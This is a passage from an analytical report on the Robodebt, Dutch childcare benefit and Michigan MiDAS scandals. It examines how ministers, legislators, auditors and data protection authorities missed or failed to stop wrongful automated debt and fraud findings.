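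Independent legal advice would have helped least in the Netherlands. The 2013 plan to spend €25 million on extra checks was lawful, and the practice of stopping whole groups' benefits developed later. An independent lawyer asked that year about the all-or-nothing rule would have concluded from the case law that it was legal. The Netherlands also already had an independent adviser on bills, the Council of State, and the cabinet had not followed its advice to include a hardship clause.

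## What ministers and parliaments knew and asked

Ministers mostly knew the three schemes from short summaries. One more detail about each scheme would have been enough for a minister or legislator to see the problem. For Robodebt, it was a sentence explaining income averaging. For the Dutch childcare benefit, it was an example of a family losing a year's benefit over a missing receipt, and for MiDAS it was the rule on unreturned questionnaires.

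Australian officials removed income averaging from the papers before Cabinet met. From 2012 onwards, Dutch ministers read about families facing enormous repayments but left the rule behind them in place. Michigan legislators could see penalty money building up in a fund.

### How averaging disappeared from the Cabinet papers

Two Australian ministers handled the proposal in early 2015. Marise Payne, the minister for human services, was in charge of DHS. Scott Morrison, the minister for social services and later prime minister, was the senior of the two. Officials spent January drafting a brief for him, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission has reconstructed the successive drafts almost hour by hour.

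On 22 January Andrew Whitecross, a DSS official who dealt with income tests, told Mark Withnell of DHS that averaging could at most identify cases worth investigating. By Whitecross's account, Withnell did not dispute this but replied that DHS lacked the staff to collect better evidence, and that it would not achieve the estimated savings of A$1.2 billion if it left out small discrepancies and people who had been on benefit for only part of the period. The savings therefore depended on DHS skipping the step that would have shown whether someone owed anything. That afternoon Withnell sent his superior, Malisa Golightly, a new version of the attachment describing the proposal, from which he had deleted every reference to averaging and to the need for legislation.

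DSS restored the legal point, but in weaker words. One of its drafts had warned that the proposal "fundamentally changes the assessment of income within the social security system". Golightly asked why DSS could not just say that legislation was necessary, and DSS shortened its comment. In the minute Golightly signed on 12 February, a single sentence on page 10 recorded DSS's advice that the measure would need legislative change. The minute did not mention averaging by name. Morrison signed it on 20 February, agreeing that DHS should develop the measure and keep working with DSS on changes to policy and law.

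Within a week DHS was looking for a way to avoid the legislation. Payne's notes of a call with Golightly on 2 February include the question of what they could do without legislating. On about 25 February Golightly told Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, that Morrison wanted to proceed without legislation. Morrison denied it, no official who testified to the NACC had heard him say it, and the NACC believed him. It thought the idea more likely came from a general understanding among senior officials that a measure needing legislation was less likely to go ahead, because the government did not control the Senate and feared defeats there.

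Wilson answered that DHS would need legislation to change how it calculated income. The next morning, 27 February, Withnell falsely assured two of her officials, Murray Kimber and Paul McBride, that the revised scheme would not use averaging. He then had his staff delete a passage explaining that DHS would spread income figures from the tax office evenly over the period of employment. They replaced it with a statement that the new approach would not change how DHS assessed income or calculated overpayments. On the checklist at the end of the document, they recorded that no legislation was required.

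The NACC was satisfied that Withnell had meant to mislead DSS. It was not satisfied that he had meant to mislead Cabinet, because by then two subordinates who believed averaging was lawful might have persuaded him that it was. Withnell gave three inconsistent accounts. In one, DHS had intended to use averaging only after a full manual investigation, but he conceded under questioning that, in that case, DHS had sent Cabinet a scheme with no worked-out method and with costings that assumed automatic averaging. The NACC suspected at times that Golightly had told him to lie, but found no evidence of it. It concluded that she had probably demanded a solution, and that he was too worn down by working for her to resist.

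Some DSS officials did not believe the new checklist's "NO" against legislation. Tony Barford wrote on 2 March that it did not match his understanding, and the next day a DSS lawyer was still preparing advice that the measure would probably need legislation. After 6 March, however, nobody in either department raised the need for legislation in connection with averaging. Meanwhile, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet told officials to cut the proposal to three pages and the checklist.

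The Expenditure Review Committee met at 4 pm on 25 March. The measure was one of 51 proposals from the social services portfolio, and the committee also had other portfolios to consider over weeks of meetings that each lasted four to six hours. Its members worked mainly from a summary by the Department of Finance, called a green brief, and paid little attention to the attached proposals. The committee approved the measure, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet supported and Finance did not.

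The number of people DHS planned to review suggested that it would change how it calculated debts, even though the proposal did not use the word "averaging". At the old rate of about 20,000 a year, reviewing all 866,857 people would have taken more than 43 years.

### Whether Morrison was entitled to rely on his department

The Royal Commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled. In February he read that the measure needed legislation, but in March he presented a proposal stating that it did not. Nobody had explained the reversal, and the Commission thought he had a duty to ask about it because the Cabinet Handbook makes ministers fully responsible for the accuracy of what they submit. It also referred him to the NACC, which was to consider whether he knew the proposal was misleading or dishonestly avoided finding out.

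In March 2026 the NACC cleared Morrison of corrupt conduct and did not accept that he should have realised the proposal was misleading. Departments often disagreed about a measure early on and settled their differences later, so ministers tended to wait for them to do so. The February minute only authorised further work, whereas the final proposal included an assurance from both departments' secretaries that they had dealt with the issues. In the NACC's view, Morrison was not a lawyer and could not be expected to work out why experts had changed their minds. Other departments had also examined the measure, and none had raised the legal problem.

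The Royal Commission and the NACC were partly answering different questions. The NACC accepted that a minister answers to Cabinet for his department's mistakes even when he is not personally at fault, but it was investigating Morrison's honesty. The two bodies also disagreed about what Morrison would have learned if he had asked why the legal advice had changed. The Royal Commission thought Wilson would have told him that DHS had dropped averaging. The NACC thought his question would have passed down through the DSS secretary and Wilson to Kimber, and that he would have been told that DSS now better understood how the scheme complied with the law.

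The NACC's prediction depends on what Kimber knew, and its report is inconsistent about that. The chapter on Morrison states that Kimber and McBride could have had no doubt by 25 March that the scheme involved averaging. The chronology concludes that both probably still did not know this in August. If the chronology is right, Morrison would have heard that averaging had been dropped, and could then have asked how DHS expected to make the savings without it. Withnell had no good answer to that question ten years later. On either account, officials would probably have reassured a minister who asked whether the scheme was lawful, but would have found it much harder to reassure one who asked how the computer would calculate a debt when someone did not answer the letter.

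In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) claimed more than the NACC had found. He wrote that its findings showed he had told the truth about DHS's longstanding practice of averaging. The NACC found that the practice existed, as a last resort after an investigation had failed. But the Royal Commission had disbelieved his evidence that officials had told him about it, and the NACC expressly left that question open. He also wrote that the scheme's implementation began after he had left the portfolio. That is true of the online system, but DHS staff were running the larger manual programme from 1 July 2015, and he held the portfolio until September. His complaint that DSS withheld its advice is fair for March, when the checklist was wrong, but he had been given the advice's conclusion in February.

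### What ministers told the public and the Senate

Christian Porter replaced Morrison on 21 September. As in March 2015, officials left out averaging, this time from the brief they prepared for the new minister. DHS then proposed to extend the scheme to two more financial years and another 780,000 people, again stating that it needed no legislation. In December the government announced that the extension would save A$1.3 billion over three years, which it would use to repair the budget and pay for other policies. After that, a minister who stopped the scheme would have had to find the money elsewhere. In April 2016 Porter marked a submission on DHS's compliance work as noted, and an offer of an in-person briefing as "Not relevant".

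Alan Tudge, minister for human services from February 2016, was the scheme's most prominent defender. In December 2016 he warned on television that the government would track down people with welfare debts and that some might go to prison. In January 2017, as reports of false debts multiplied, he said the system was working. The Royal Commission found that he had used information about individual recipients in the media to discourage criticism, and called this an abuse of power. Porter also publicly defended the scheme that month. The Commission found that he could not rationally have been satisfied that the scheme was lawful, because he did not know whether the Cabinet proposal had mentioned averaging.

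Tudge was much better informed by 22 May 2017, when the consultancy PwC presented its review of the online system to him. Jason McNamara, a DHS official who attended, told the NACC that ministers would have seen it as "a complete stuff up by the Public Service". By his account, the slides made clear that the system was producing many inaccurate debts and would not deliver the expected savings. The NACC agreed that the slides had set out the system's failings in full. But PwC's assignment was to improve the process and did not cover whether averaging was lawful.

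PwC was also supposed to deliver a written report but never did. The Royal Commission blamed the DHS secretary, Kathryn Campbell. The NACC concluded it was more likely that Golightly had told the firm not to deliver it, because she feared that someone would leak it or obtain it under freedom of information law. DHS could keep the slides confidential by attaching them to a Cabinet submission. The minister therefore had the facts, but there was no final report for Parliament to request.

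The Senate's Community Affairs References Committee held an inquiry in the first half of 2017 and took evidence from people with disputed debts. In June it recommended that the government suspend the scheme until it had made the procedure fair. The government was free to ignore this and continued the scheme. A second inquiry began in 2019. This time the committee asked for the legal advice behind the scheme, and the government refused, claiming public interest immunity, which means that releasing a document would do more harm than good. The Senate can in principle insist on seeing such documents, but it rarely punishes a minister who refuses. The Royal Commission later obtained the 2014 advice.

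Stuart Robert, who became minister for government services in 2019, continued to defend the accuracy of the debts in public. He told the Royal Commission that he had private doubts but felt bound by Cabinet solidarity, the convention that ministers publicly support collective decisions. The Commission said he had gone well beyond supporting a policy by citing figures he knew could not be right.

### The Dutch campaign against fraud

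In June 2013, soon after the press reported the Bulgarian fraud, the Dutch cabinet set up a ministerial committee on fraud under the prime minister, Mark Rutte. Its members included Lodewijk Asscher, the minister of social affairs, and Frans Weekers, the state secretary of finance in charge of the tax administration. The committee did not specifically discuss how the tax administration was treating parents, because each ministry remained responsible for fraud in its own field.

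It did influence the general approach. According to the Dutch House of Representatives, it called for a hard line using all available means, stressed people's own responsibility for using benefits correctly, and confirmed that new anti-fraud measures should rest on business cases. That autumn its members softened a letter to parliament by adding that fraud was different from an honest mistake and that the authorities should act proportionately. The tax administration's campaign was by then running at full strength, and the new wording had almost no effect on it. Rutte testified in 2020 that the emphasis on toughness might have made officials feel they could cross boundaries.

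The business case for benefits was the plan for extra checks, with its yearly recovery target. Officials at the Ministry of Social Affairs had pressed for a plan that would bring in money from benefits, and €16.5 million of the €25 million that the business case provided came from the ministry's childcare budget. The ministry therefore had a financial interest in less childcare benefit being paid. Weekers told the House's committee that he had known of the business case but not how officials would meet its target.

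In December 2018, on her second day as director of the benefits department, Agaath Cleyndert had to postpone decisions on 1,950 objections by six weeks. The staff who should have handled them had spent the last months of the year checking for errors so that the department could meet its target.

### De Appelbloesem and the two ministries

Dutch politicians knew of a specific case long before CAF 11. Parents using the childminding agency De Appelbloesem had not paid their own share of the costs, and the tax administration wanted all their benefit back. The case reached the House in the autumn of 2010. In January 2011 ministers replied by letter that parents who felt deceived could hold the agency liable, but it had gone bankrupt six months earlier. Weekers, who had co-signed the letter, testified that he had not known about the bankruptcy.

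In October 2012 the head of the tax administration, Peter Veld, warned Weekers that many parents were affected and that full repayment would cost each of them roughly a normal year's salary. His officials proposed to spare parents the years for which the benefit was already final. Weekers wanted to be more lenient and collect only the contributions parents had failed to pay. He approved a plan for this on 17 December. Two days later, the Council of State ruled that the tax administration had been right to set one such parent's benefit at zero. Officials then advised Weekers that he had no legal alternative to full recovery, and he gave way.

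That advice was too pessimistic. In 2009 the State Advocate, the government's outside lawyer, had thought the law left room for a proportional reduction and considered the strict rule only "arguable". Even if the court had since ruled out that reading, ministers could still propose a new law.

Asscher was the minister who would have had to do so. In February 2013 his officials sent him a memorandum about the ruling. It dealt mainly with a loophole that let childminders hand parents' contributions back to them as gifts, and Asscher had to decide whether to tighten the law to prevent this. His officials also mentioned that parents had to repay large sums and remarked, under the heading on publicity, that this was distressing for them. He agreed to leave the law unchanged. Recovery from the De Appelbloesem parents began in June 2013. In 2020 Asscher told the committee that he should have picked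 up on the remark about parents' distress and asked what was going on.

In August 2013 Asscher's officials described full repayment as a very severe penalty for parents who had believed advertisements for free childcare. He received letters from or on behalf of victims of De Appelbloesem in December 2013 and June 2014. Late in 2014, after a similar case at an organisation called De Parel, the tax administration proposed to reclaim only the unpaid contribution. Eric Wiebes, who had succeeded Weekers, supported the proposal and was prepared to raise it with Asscher if their officials could not agree. The officials at Social Affairs did not want to change the law. Nobody at the tax administration pressed Wiebes to take the proposal further, he gave it no more thought, and the all-or-nothing rule lasted another five years.

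The split between the Dutch ministries made it easy to leave the rule unchanged. Finance carried out the rule and could see its effect on parents, but Social Affairs was responsible for the law. No concrete reform proposal ever reached Asscher, the Social Affairs minister, so neither minister had to refuse one.

He was also working on another solution, "direct funding", in which the state would pay childcare organisations itself and parents would no longer receive large advances that they might have to repay. This would have dealt with the problem for future claims, but it remained a plan for more than three years. Tamara van Ark, the state secretary who took over childcare in October 2017, noticed the many recoveries but regarded them as a normal feature of a system that was about to be replaced. In April 2018 she abandoned direct funding at the urging of Menno Snel, Wiebes's successor,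 which left the old system in place and, for the time being, the old rule.

### What the Dutch House asked, and what it passed

MPs could have seen sooner how widespread the problem was if ministers had answered their questions properly. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman published a critical report on CAF 11. An MP then asked in writing whether parents had suffered unnecessarily because their benefit had been stopped abruptly. The government answered in September that there was no evidence of this. Sandra Palmen had recommended compensation in a memo six months earlier, but nobody had shown the memo to Wiebes, the state secretary who signed off the answer and later described it as idiotic.

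The House's committee found that this was part of a pattern. Ministers had repeatedly given the House information that was incomplete, wrong or late, and officials had sometimes selected it to achieve a political or legal result. Ministers had also used the exception for officials' "personal policy views" to withhold more documents than it justified. Poor record-keeping made the problem worse, and the committee itself had trouble reconstructing what ministers had known.

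Pieter Omtzigt of the Christian Democrats, whose party was in the governing coalition from October 2017, and Renske Leijten of the opposition Socialist Party were particularly persistent in asking questions. Pressure from the House had uneven results. After questions in July 2018, Van Ark promised to explore a proportional rule, but the work never got properly under way. In a debate in March 2019, Snel announced an investigation into other CAF cases, but it began only in September. That summer he learned how many parents in those cases had debts and agreed that forced collection should continue. The House insisted that he suspend it, and in early November he did. This was the most immediate relief that parliament achieved for those families, and it required no change in the law.

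The House was also partly to blame for the rules. In 2005 it passed the benefits law without a hardship clause, after considering one. In 2013 Weekers told it that stricter checks could affect law-abiding people, for instance by delaying their payments. That seriously understated the harm, but it did warn MPs that the campaign would affect innocent people.

The 2020 parliamentary report, after which the cabinet resigned, dealt with ministers and senior officials because the House of Representatives had left its own role out of the committee's task. The House's later inquiry report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024), examined that role and concluded that parliament had largely failed both as a legislator and as an overseer. It found that parliament had passed poor-quality laws and then not repaired them, and that MPs and journalists had helped drive the tough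 line on fraud. Because MPs wrote this about their own institution, it is hard to dismiss as an attempt to shift blame. The bad answers also explain only part of the failure, since the House could see without any confidential memo that the law had no hardship clause.

### Michigan's penalty fund

Michigan's legislators made the unemployment agency's mistakes unusually expensive for the people it accused. Under state law, accused people had 30 days to contest a finding of fraud, according to *Rep. Levin*, a May 2016 report by the radio station Michigan Public. After that, the state could begin to collect the fourfold penalty. Under MiDAS, no official had examined the case and many people never received the notice, so the conditions that might have justified a short deadline and a heavy penalty were missing.

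Most of the penalties went into the agency's contingent fund, which grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to $155 million by late 2016. The Guardian's *Michigan unemployment agency made 20,000 false fraud accusations* (2016) reported these amounts, using figures from an agency of the state's House of Representatives. MiDAS cannot account for all of the growth, because it started two years after 2011, but findings of fraud rose sharply as soon as it went live.

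In December 2016 the Republican-led legislature passed a bill to take $10 million from the fund to balance the state budget. According to The Guardian, the state had by then repaid just over half that amount, $5.4 million, to 2,571 people it had wrongly accused. In the same week as the vote, the agency published a review of 22,427 automated findings, 93 per cent of which had been wrong. The legislature also passed a bill that week to write the agency's new procedure for fraud cases into law.

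A wrong finding brought in money if the claimant did not appeal, while a proper investigation took staff time. That incentive could matter even if nobody had planned it. Legislators could have become suspicious without understanding the software, because the size of the fund was in their own budget papers. They could have asked whether fraud in Michigan had really risen so much since 2013 or whether the agency had changed how it identified fraud, and how many findings survived an appeal.

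Governor Rick Snyder's administration, which had introduced the $47 million MiDAS system, was slow to review old cases after it ended automatic findings. In 2016 Sander Levin, a Democratic member of Congress from Michigan, asked it to review every finding since the software's launch. It agreed to review some, but argued that state law prevented it from reopening findings more than a year old, which by then would have excluded most of the automated ones.

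### Federal supervision of Michigan

The US Department of Labor was in a stronger position than most outside overseers, because it pays for the administration of state unemployment programmes. But it depended on others to tell it what was happening. In 2015 Steve Gray, who ran a legal clinic for unemployed people at the University of Michigan, filed a complaint with the department about MiDAS. The department did not warn all states about computer matches until that October, two years after MiDAS went live and after Michigan had ended automatic findings.

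The department was more useful in the dispute over old cases. According to Levin, it advised that the one-year limit did not apply where the state had failed to follow federal rules, which removed the governor's main reason for not reopening those cases. Levin also warned that Michigan could lose its federal administrative money. He told Michigan Public that the agency was still breaking federal requirements on notice and due process nine months after it had supposedly put people back in charge of fraud decisions. Lawyers for claimants also doubted that much had changed, and described hearings at which the official who had signed a finding could not explain its basis.

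This pressure contributed a good deal to the review Michigan published in December 2016, but the review covered less than half of the fraud findings from the MiDAS period. Levin asked the state to examine the other 30,000.

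## Audit offices and data protection authorities

When Michigan's unemployment agency rechecked 22,427 automated fraud findings in 2016, it withdrew 20,965 of them. Checking a few dozen files in 2014 would have exposed the problem. Auditors in all three places had the power to demand such files, and so did the privacy regulators in Australia and the Netherlands. They mostly examined other things, such as whether savings had materialised, whether computer systems were secure and whether agencies were missing fraud. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found serious violations, but only after the tax administration had ended the practices.

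### Auditing a system and auditing its decisions

Auditors who examine savings check whether a measure brought in the money the government expected. Those who examine controls or security check whether only authorised staff can change records, whether data pass between systems intact and whether outsiders can break in. An agency can do well on all these checks and still demand money from people who owe nothing. In a savings audit, money collected on false debts looks like success until the government has to refund it.

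To find out whether decisions are right, an auditor has to draw a random sample and redo each decision from the evidence. In the earlier Michigan example, where software generated a $12,000 debt, she would get the weekly payroll from the man's employer, see that he earned nothing in the eight weeks for which he claimed benefits, and record the finding as wrong. Reusing the agency's formula would repeat its error, because dividing his quarterly wages by 13 gives the same false $500 a week. Since the agency accused him of fraud, she would also have to look for evidence that he lied.

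A small sample can reveal a high error rate. If 85 per cent of findings are wrong, a random sample of 30 has less than a one in 100,000 chance of including 15 or fewer wrong ones. An auditor who drew 60 findings and found 51 wrong could put the true error rate between roughly 74 and 92 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. That range is too wide to calculate refunds, but it is more than precise enough to justify stopping the system.

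American unemployment agencies were already doing something similar for a different purpose. Under a federal programme called Benefit Accuracy Measurement, state staff re-investigate a sample of claims, including decisions that someone is ineligible. The U.S. Department of Labor requires them to verify the claimant's wages, reason for unemployment and efforts to find work. The department (2016) uses the results to estimate improper payments. It is unclear whether the sample included fraud findings about weeks paid long before. But Michigan had staff who knew how to do this test throughout the MiDAS years, and it could have given them some fraud findings to check.

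### Michigan's two audits of 2016

The Michigan Auditor General's *Archive 2016* lists two relevant audits: "Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS)", released in February, and "Claimant Services", released in April.

The February audit examined the computer system. Most importantly, it found that judges had affirmed only 8 per cent of the fraud findings that people appealed, dismissed 64 per cent and sent 22 per cent back to the agency for review (Associated Press, 2017). In cases that did not involve fraud, judges sided with the agency 21 per cent of the time, the television station FOX 17 reported in *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

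The agency could accept the audit while largely avoiding the question of why its accusations failed before a judge. It told the station that the audit had "noted a number of items" for improving security and access controls, and that nobody had breached the MiDAS servers. On appeals, it addressed a recommendation about processing controls meant to make the process more efficient, and described changes to how MiDAS worked with the hearing system's software.

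The agency had to prove intent, and it did so in about 8 per cent of contested cases. This is not the share of accused people who were guilty, because people with a good defence are probably more likely to appeal, a judge may dismiss a case over the agency's defective paperwork, and a case sent back is still undecided. FOX 17 went too far in treating the other 92 per cent as presumed innocent.

The April audit looked more directly at the agency's decisions. Gerdes (2016), a bankruptcy lawyer, quotes its main findings in *"Robo-Fraud" Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases*. Between 1 October 2013 and 31 March 2015, the agency issued 60,324 findings of intentional misrepresentation on 47,350 claims. The auditors examined 60 of these findings. In 46 of them, involving 22 people, the claimant had not answered the agency's original request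 for information. The agency had not warned these people that silence would lead to a finding of fraud, and it charged them $184,795 in penalties, an average of about $8,400 each.

Replying to the agency gave claimants little protection. Its form asked only whether they had intentionally given false information to obtain benefits and why they had thought they were entitled to them. Answering "yes" to the first question amounted to a confession, but the agency could also find fraud if a claimant answered "no" and ticked one of three particular answers to the second. The auditors gave the example of a claimant who denied lying and ticked that they needed the money, which the auditors thought might not be enough to support a finding of fraud. In its letters, the agency then told claimants that they had intentionally misled it, without giving the facts or reasons that state and federal law required.

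The auditors nevertheless accepted that the agency's attempts to obtain information from claimants had met state requirements and those in a federal handbook. They recommended further attempts to improve due process. The agency could therefore pass that part of the audit even if it had declared someone a fraudster after receiving no reply, as long as it had followed the official contact procedure.

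The auditors sampled 60 of the agency's fraud findings and examined its procedure, including how it had contacted people, what information it had considered and what it had put in its letters. If they had also obtained weekly pay records for those cases and counted how many people had committed fraud, they could have published an error rate eight months before the agency did.

### What the 93 per cent measures

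The famous figure comes from the agency's own review, published in December 2016. MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The agency had rechecked 22,427 and upheld 1,462. The rest give the percentage:

20,965 ÷ 22,427 ≈ 93.5%

This figure is the share of purely automated fraud findings in the first large batch the agency reviewed that it no longer believed to be fraud. It does not cover MiDAS's ordinary decisions on who should receive benefits, or fraud findings in which staff took part. The batch was not a random sample, so the figure may not apply to the other automated findings.

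The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency finished its review in August 2017. It had examined 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed, according to its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), and the results were less extreme.

| Findings reviewed | Number | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated findings in the first batch, December 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
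| All automated findings, August 2017 | 40,195 | 85% |
| Findings that an investigator had also handled, August 2017 | 22,589 | 44% |

Across the two groups in the August review, the agency reversed about 44,100 findings, or 70 per cent of the total. The 85 per cent figure is a better measure of the software alone because it covers the whole period. If the 40,195 automated findings include all of the first batch, the agency reversed about 74 per cent of the rest.

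The agency reversed 44 per cent of the cases that an investigator had reviewed or acted on. A system can therefore be badly wrong even when staff review every accusation, particularly if they start from the computer's conclusion.

A reversal also does not mean that the person owed nothing. According to the agency, in most of the reversed cases people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. In others, the employer had reported wages for the quarter, and the agency later found that the person had not earned them in the weeks they claimed benefits, which is the averaging error. The difference affects the refund. Excluding interest, someone with a genuine overpayment of $1,000 and a fourfold penalty owed $5,000 before the review and could still owe $1,000 after it, while the man in the averaging example should have owed nothing.

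The number of people wrongly accused is less certain than the percentage. Carr and others put it at about 40,000. In the spring of 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency used the same number for the people whose cases it was reviewing (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017), and it did not clear all of them. By August it put the number of people with cases from the period at 49,910, but it counted reversals by case rather than by person. The agency's totals also shifted. In January 2017 it had described the roughly 30,000 remaining cases as ones that staff had handled (*UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer*, 2017), but the August figures include almost 18,000 more automated findings than the first batch.

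The agency also did the reviewing itself. It had defended these findings and kept the penalties for years, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate its mistakes. By 2016, though, it was under pressure to clear people. Congressman Sander Levin was warning that the federal government would have to withhold more than $100 million if Michigan did not revisit the cases (Klinefelter, 2016, *Levin*). An outside auditor who rechecked a few hundred randomly chosen cases would have settled the matter more convincingly and much sooner.

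### Why the auditors came too late

Earlier auditors had pushed Michigan to look harder for fraud. In March 2011 the Auditor General estimated that missed overpayments and undetected fraud had cost taxpayers $260 million, according to Michigan Public (2011). The state's unemployment agency disputed the audit, but that year it began work on a system that would look for fraud much more aggressively. Its other motives were to replace a 30-year-old mainframe and to shed more than 400 workers, about a third of its staff, according to Charette in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*.

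The 2011 audit was not wrong to look for missed fraud, but an auditor who counts only missed fraud encourages an agency to accuse more people without checking that the accusations are accurate. After MiDAS's automated fraud findings ended, a later audit still criticised the agency for possibly missing another $840 million in penalties, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential.

Auditors could have become suspicious of MiDAS without inside knowledge of the software. In the year to March 2015 it detected about 27,000 fraudulent claims, five times the usual number, and Michigan collected $57 million, according to Levin's figures in The Hill's *Levin demands review of alleged fraud in Michigan's jobless benefits program*. Levin said the agency re-evaluated only findings that people had appealed until the autumn of 2015. In August 2014, ten months after MiDAS went live, the California State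 Auditor (2014) acted on the same kind of warning in its own state. It criticised California's unemployment department and appeals board because neither tracked why judges were overturning so many of the department's decisions.

An audit of the data might have caught part of the problem. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that records obtained by the Detroit Free Press point to a major fault in importing data into MiDAS, which meant the system often accused people without all the information it needed. But repairing the import would not have corrected the practice of treating an unanswered questionnaire as proof of intent.

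Michigan put staff back into fraud decisions in August 2015, about six months before the first of the 2016 audits appeared. By then lawyers had noticed a surge in appeals, and Steve Gray and a colleague had written to the US Department of Labor in May. Charette also mentions federal pressure and internal warnings, which the agency resisted. The auditors may have had influence before they published, since agencies usually answer auditors' questions and see their findings in draft. The agency told the auditors it had begun reviewing its fraud process in 2015, but their sample ended in March of that year, so they could not tell from it whether the new human review worked.

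The safeguard of staff review added only four or five days to each fraud case and needed little extra money or staff, according to an analysis for legislators, the Michigan Legislature's *Unemployment Insurance Amendments* (2016). That makes it harder to defend leaving it out in 2013. It also suggests that the review was brief, which fits complaints from claimants' lawyers that officials were signing findings they could not explain.

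### Australia's auditors looked at the savings

The Australian National Audit Office reports to Parliament and chooses its own subjects. In February 2017, at the height of the public argument about Robodebt, it published an audit of how DHS and DSS managed selected budget measures against fraud and non-compliance. The auditors examined how the departments had carried out the measures and whether the departments could show that the measures had saved as much as promised. They did not recalculate a sample of debts or examine whether income averaging was lawful.

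It was reasonable for auditors to ask about savings. Robodebt's projected savings depended on false debts, so an auditor who traced the money back to individual recipients would soon have found the formula behind the debts. But an auditor who only compares the value of debts raised with the budget forecast will count a debt of A$5,850 against a woman who owes nothing as progress towards the forecast.

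In 2014, DHS compared averaged debts with manually calculated ones, which was close to the test an auditor should have run. It had the result before Cabinet approved the scheme. The Audit Office could have demanded this analysis if it had known to ask. A standard request to every agency that automates debts for any comparison of automated and manual results would have covered it.

The Audit Office could also have examined legality, since auditors can ask an agency for the legal advice behind a programme. In early 2017 DHS had no legal advice on averaging, and DSS had two contradictory opinions. An auditor who had asked both departments for all their advice would at least have seen that they had not settled whether averaging was lawful.

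### The Dutch auditors and the limits of a sample

The Netherlands Court of Audit checks every year whether ministries have collected and spent public money lawfully. Such an audit is good at finding benefits paid to people who do not qualify, but it is much less likely to catch a tax administration that takes back too much under an all-or-nothing rule approved by the highest court, because the money counts as lawfully due. The Court of Audit's first broad study of the algorithms used in central government appeared in January 2021, more than a year after that rule had ended.

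Redoing a sample of decisions would have worked less well in the Dutch case than in Michigan. The family that could not prove it had paid the last €200 of its childcare costs faced a demand for €10,000. An auditor applying the law as the courts then read it would have reached the same figure and recorded the decision as correct. To see the problem, the auditor would also have had to record what the family would have owed under a proportional rule, roughly €182. A list of such comparisons would have been hard for a minister to ignore, even if every decision on it was lawful.

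The ordinary test would have been enough for the group investigations. If an auditor had opened the CAF 11 parents' files and looked for the evidence that justified stopping each parent's benefit, they would often have found only that the family used a suspect childcare organisation.

The Central Government Audit Service, the internal auditor for the Dutch ministries, eventually examined the files for the investigation of other CAF cases that Menno Snel had promised the House. It reported in March 2020 that officials had used features of the CAF 11 approach in other cases too. A committee advising on compensation, led by the former minister Piet Hein Donner, drew on this work to conclude that the tax administration had shown institutional bias beyond CAF 11. This widened the group of parents who could expect redress. The audit report came six years after the action against the CAF 11 parents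 began. The service belongs to the Ministry of Finance, whose minister could have commissioned the same work at any time.

### What Australia's Information Commissioner could examine

Privacy regulators can oversee debt recovery as well as data leaks, because most privacy laws also require organisations to keep personal information accurate. Under Australia's Privacy Act, an agency must take reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses is accurate, complete and relevant for the purpose. An accurate annual income figure from the tax office can still fail that test when DHS uses it as evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

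The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner enforces the Act. It can investigate an agency without a complaint and make a binding finding that the agency has interfered with people's privacy. It also issues voluntary guidelines on data matching, the comparison of records from different sources to find discrepancies. Under these guidelines, an agency should write a protocol describing the data, the purpose and the safeguards, and give the Commissioner a copy. A 1990 law regulates matching that relies on tax file numbers, but DHS ran its comparison of employers' annual totals under the voluntary guidelines.

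The Commissioner knew that DHS was matching welfare and tax records, and the government funded the office to oversee privacy in DHS's expanding programme. DHS had long matched data, but in 2015 it began treating a mismatch as the basis of a debt rather than a reason to investigate. The existing protocol predated this change, and DHS did not replace it until 2017. A regulator who read about the matching, but not about how DHS turned a mismatch into a debt, had little reason for alarm.

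That explanation doesn't hold after January 2017, when newspapers were describing averaging in detail. The office carried out privacy assessments, a form of audit, of DHS's matching programmes, but it never formally investigated whether averaged income was accurate enough to use. Several things probably held it back. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was already investigating, and regulators try not to duplicate each other's work. The question also looked like one of social security law, on which DSS was giving assurances. The office was also weak. In 2014 the government had announced plans to abolish it, then failed to get the bill through the Senate. It dropped the plan only in 2016, after the office had lost money and staff.

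The office did look into a more familiar privacy problem, the release of a critic's personal details to a journalist. It made inquiries in 2017 and closed the matter in 2018 without taking action. Action on that release would not have helped the hundreds of thousands of people with averaged debts. A finding that averaging breached the accuracy rule might have helped them, because DHS would have had to collect evidence of fortnightly income before using the tax figure against anyone.

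### The Dutch Data Protection Authority's findings and fines

The Dutch authority went much further than its Australian counterpart. In July 2020 it reported that the benefits department had broken the law in three ways in its use of nationality. The department should have deleted its records of Dutch citizens' second nationality in January 2014, but in 2018 it still held them for some 1.4 million people. It had also used applicants' nationality as an indicator in the risk-classification model and to search for organised fraud. The authority found both uses discriminatory as well as unlawful, since officials could have done the work without using nationality. In December 2021 the authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million.

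A second investigation covered a blacklist called the Fraud Signalling Facility (FSV), in which the tax administration recorded suspicions of fraud. More than 270,000 people were on it, many without knowing. Some entries were wrong or out of date, and people on the list could be refused a payment arrangement for their debts. The authority reported in October 2021 and imposed a fine of €3.7 million in April 2022, its largest until then. The violations included having no legal basis for the list, keeping data too long and securing them poorly.

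| Practice | In use until | Authority's report | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality in the risk model | 2018 | July 2020 | December 2021, €2.75 million for all three nationality violations |
| Nationality in searches for organised fraud | February 2019 | July 2020 | Same fine |
| FSV blacklist | February 2020 | October 2021 | April 2022, €3.7 million |

None of these decisions stopped a practice, because the tax administration had ended each one before the authority reported on it. The fines were also a weak penalty, since one part of the state was paying another and no official paid personally. The reports were still valuable because they officially established that discrimination had occurred, which many parents had long suspected but could not prove from their own files.

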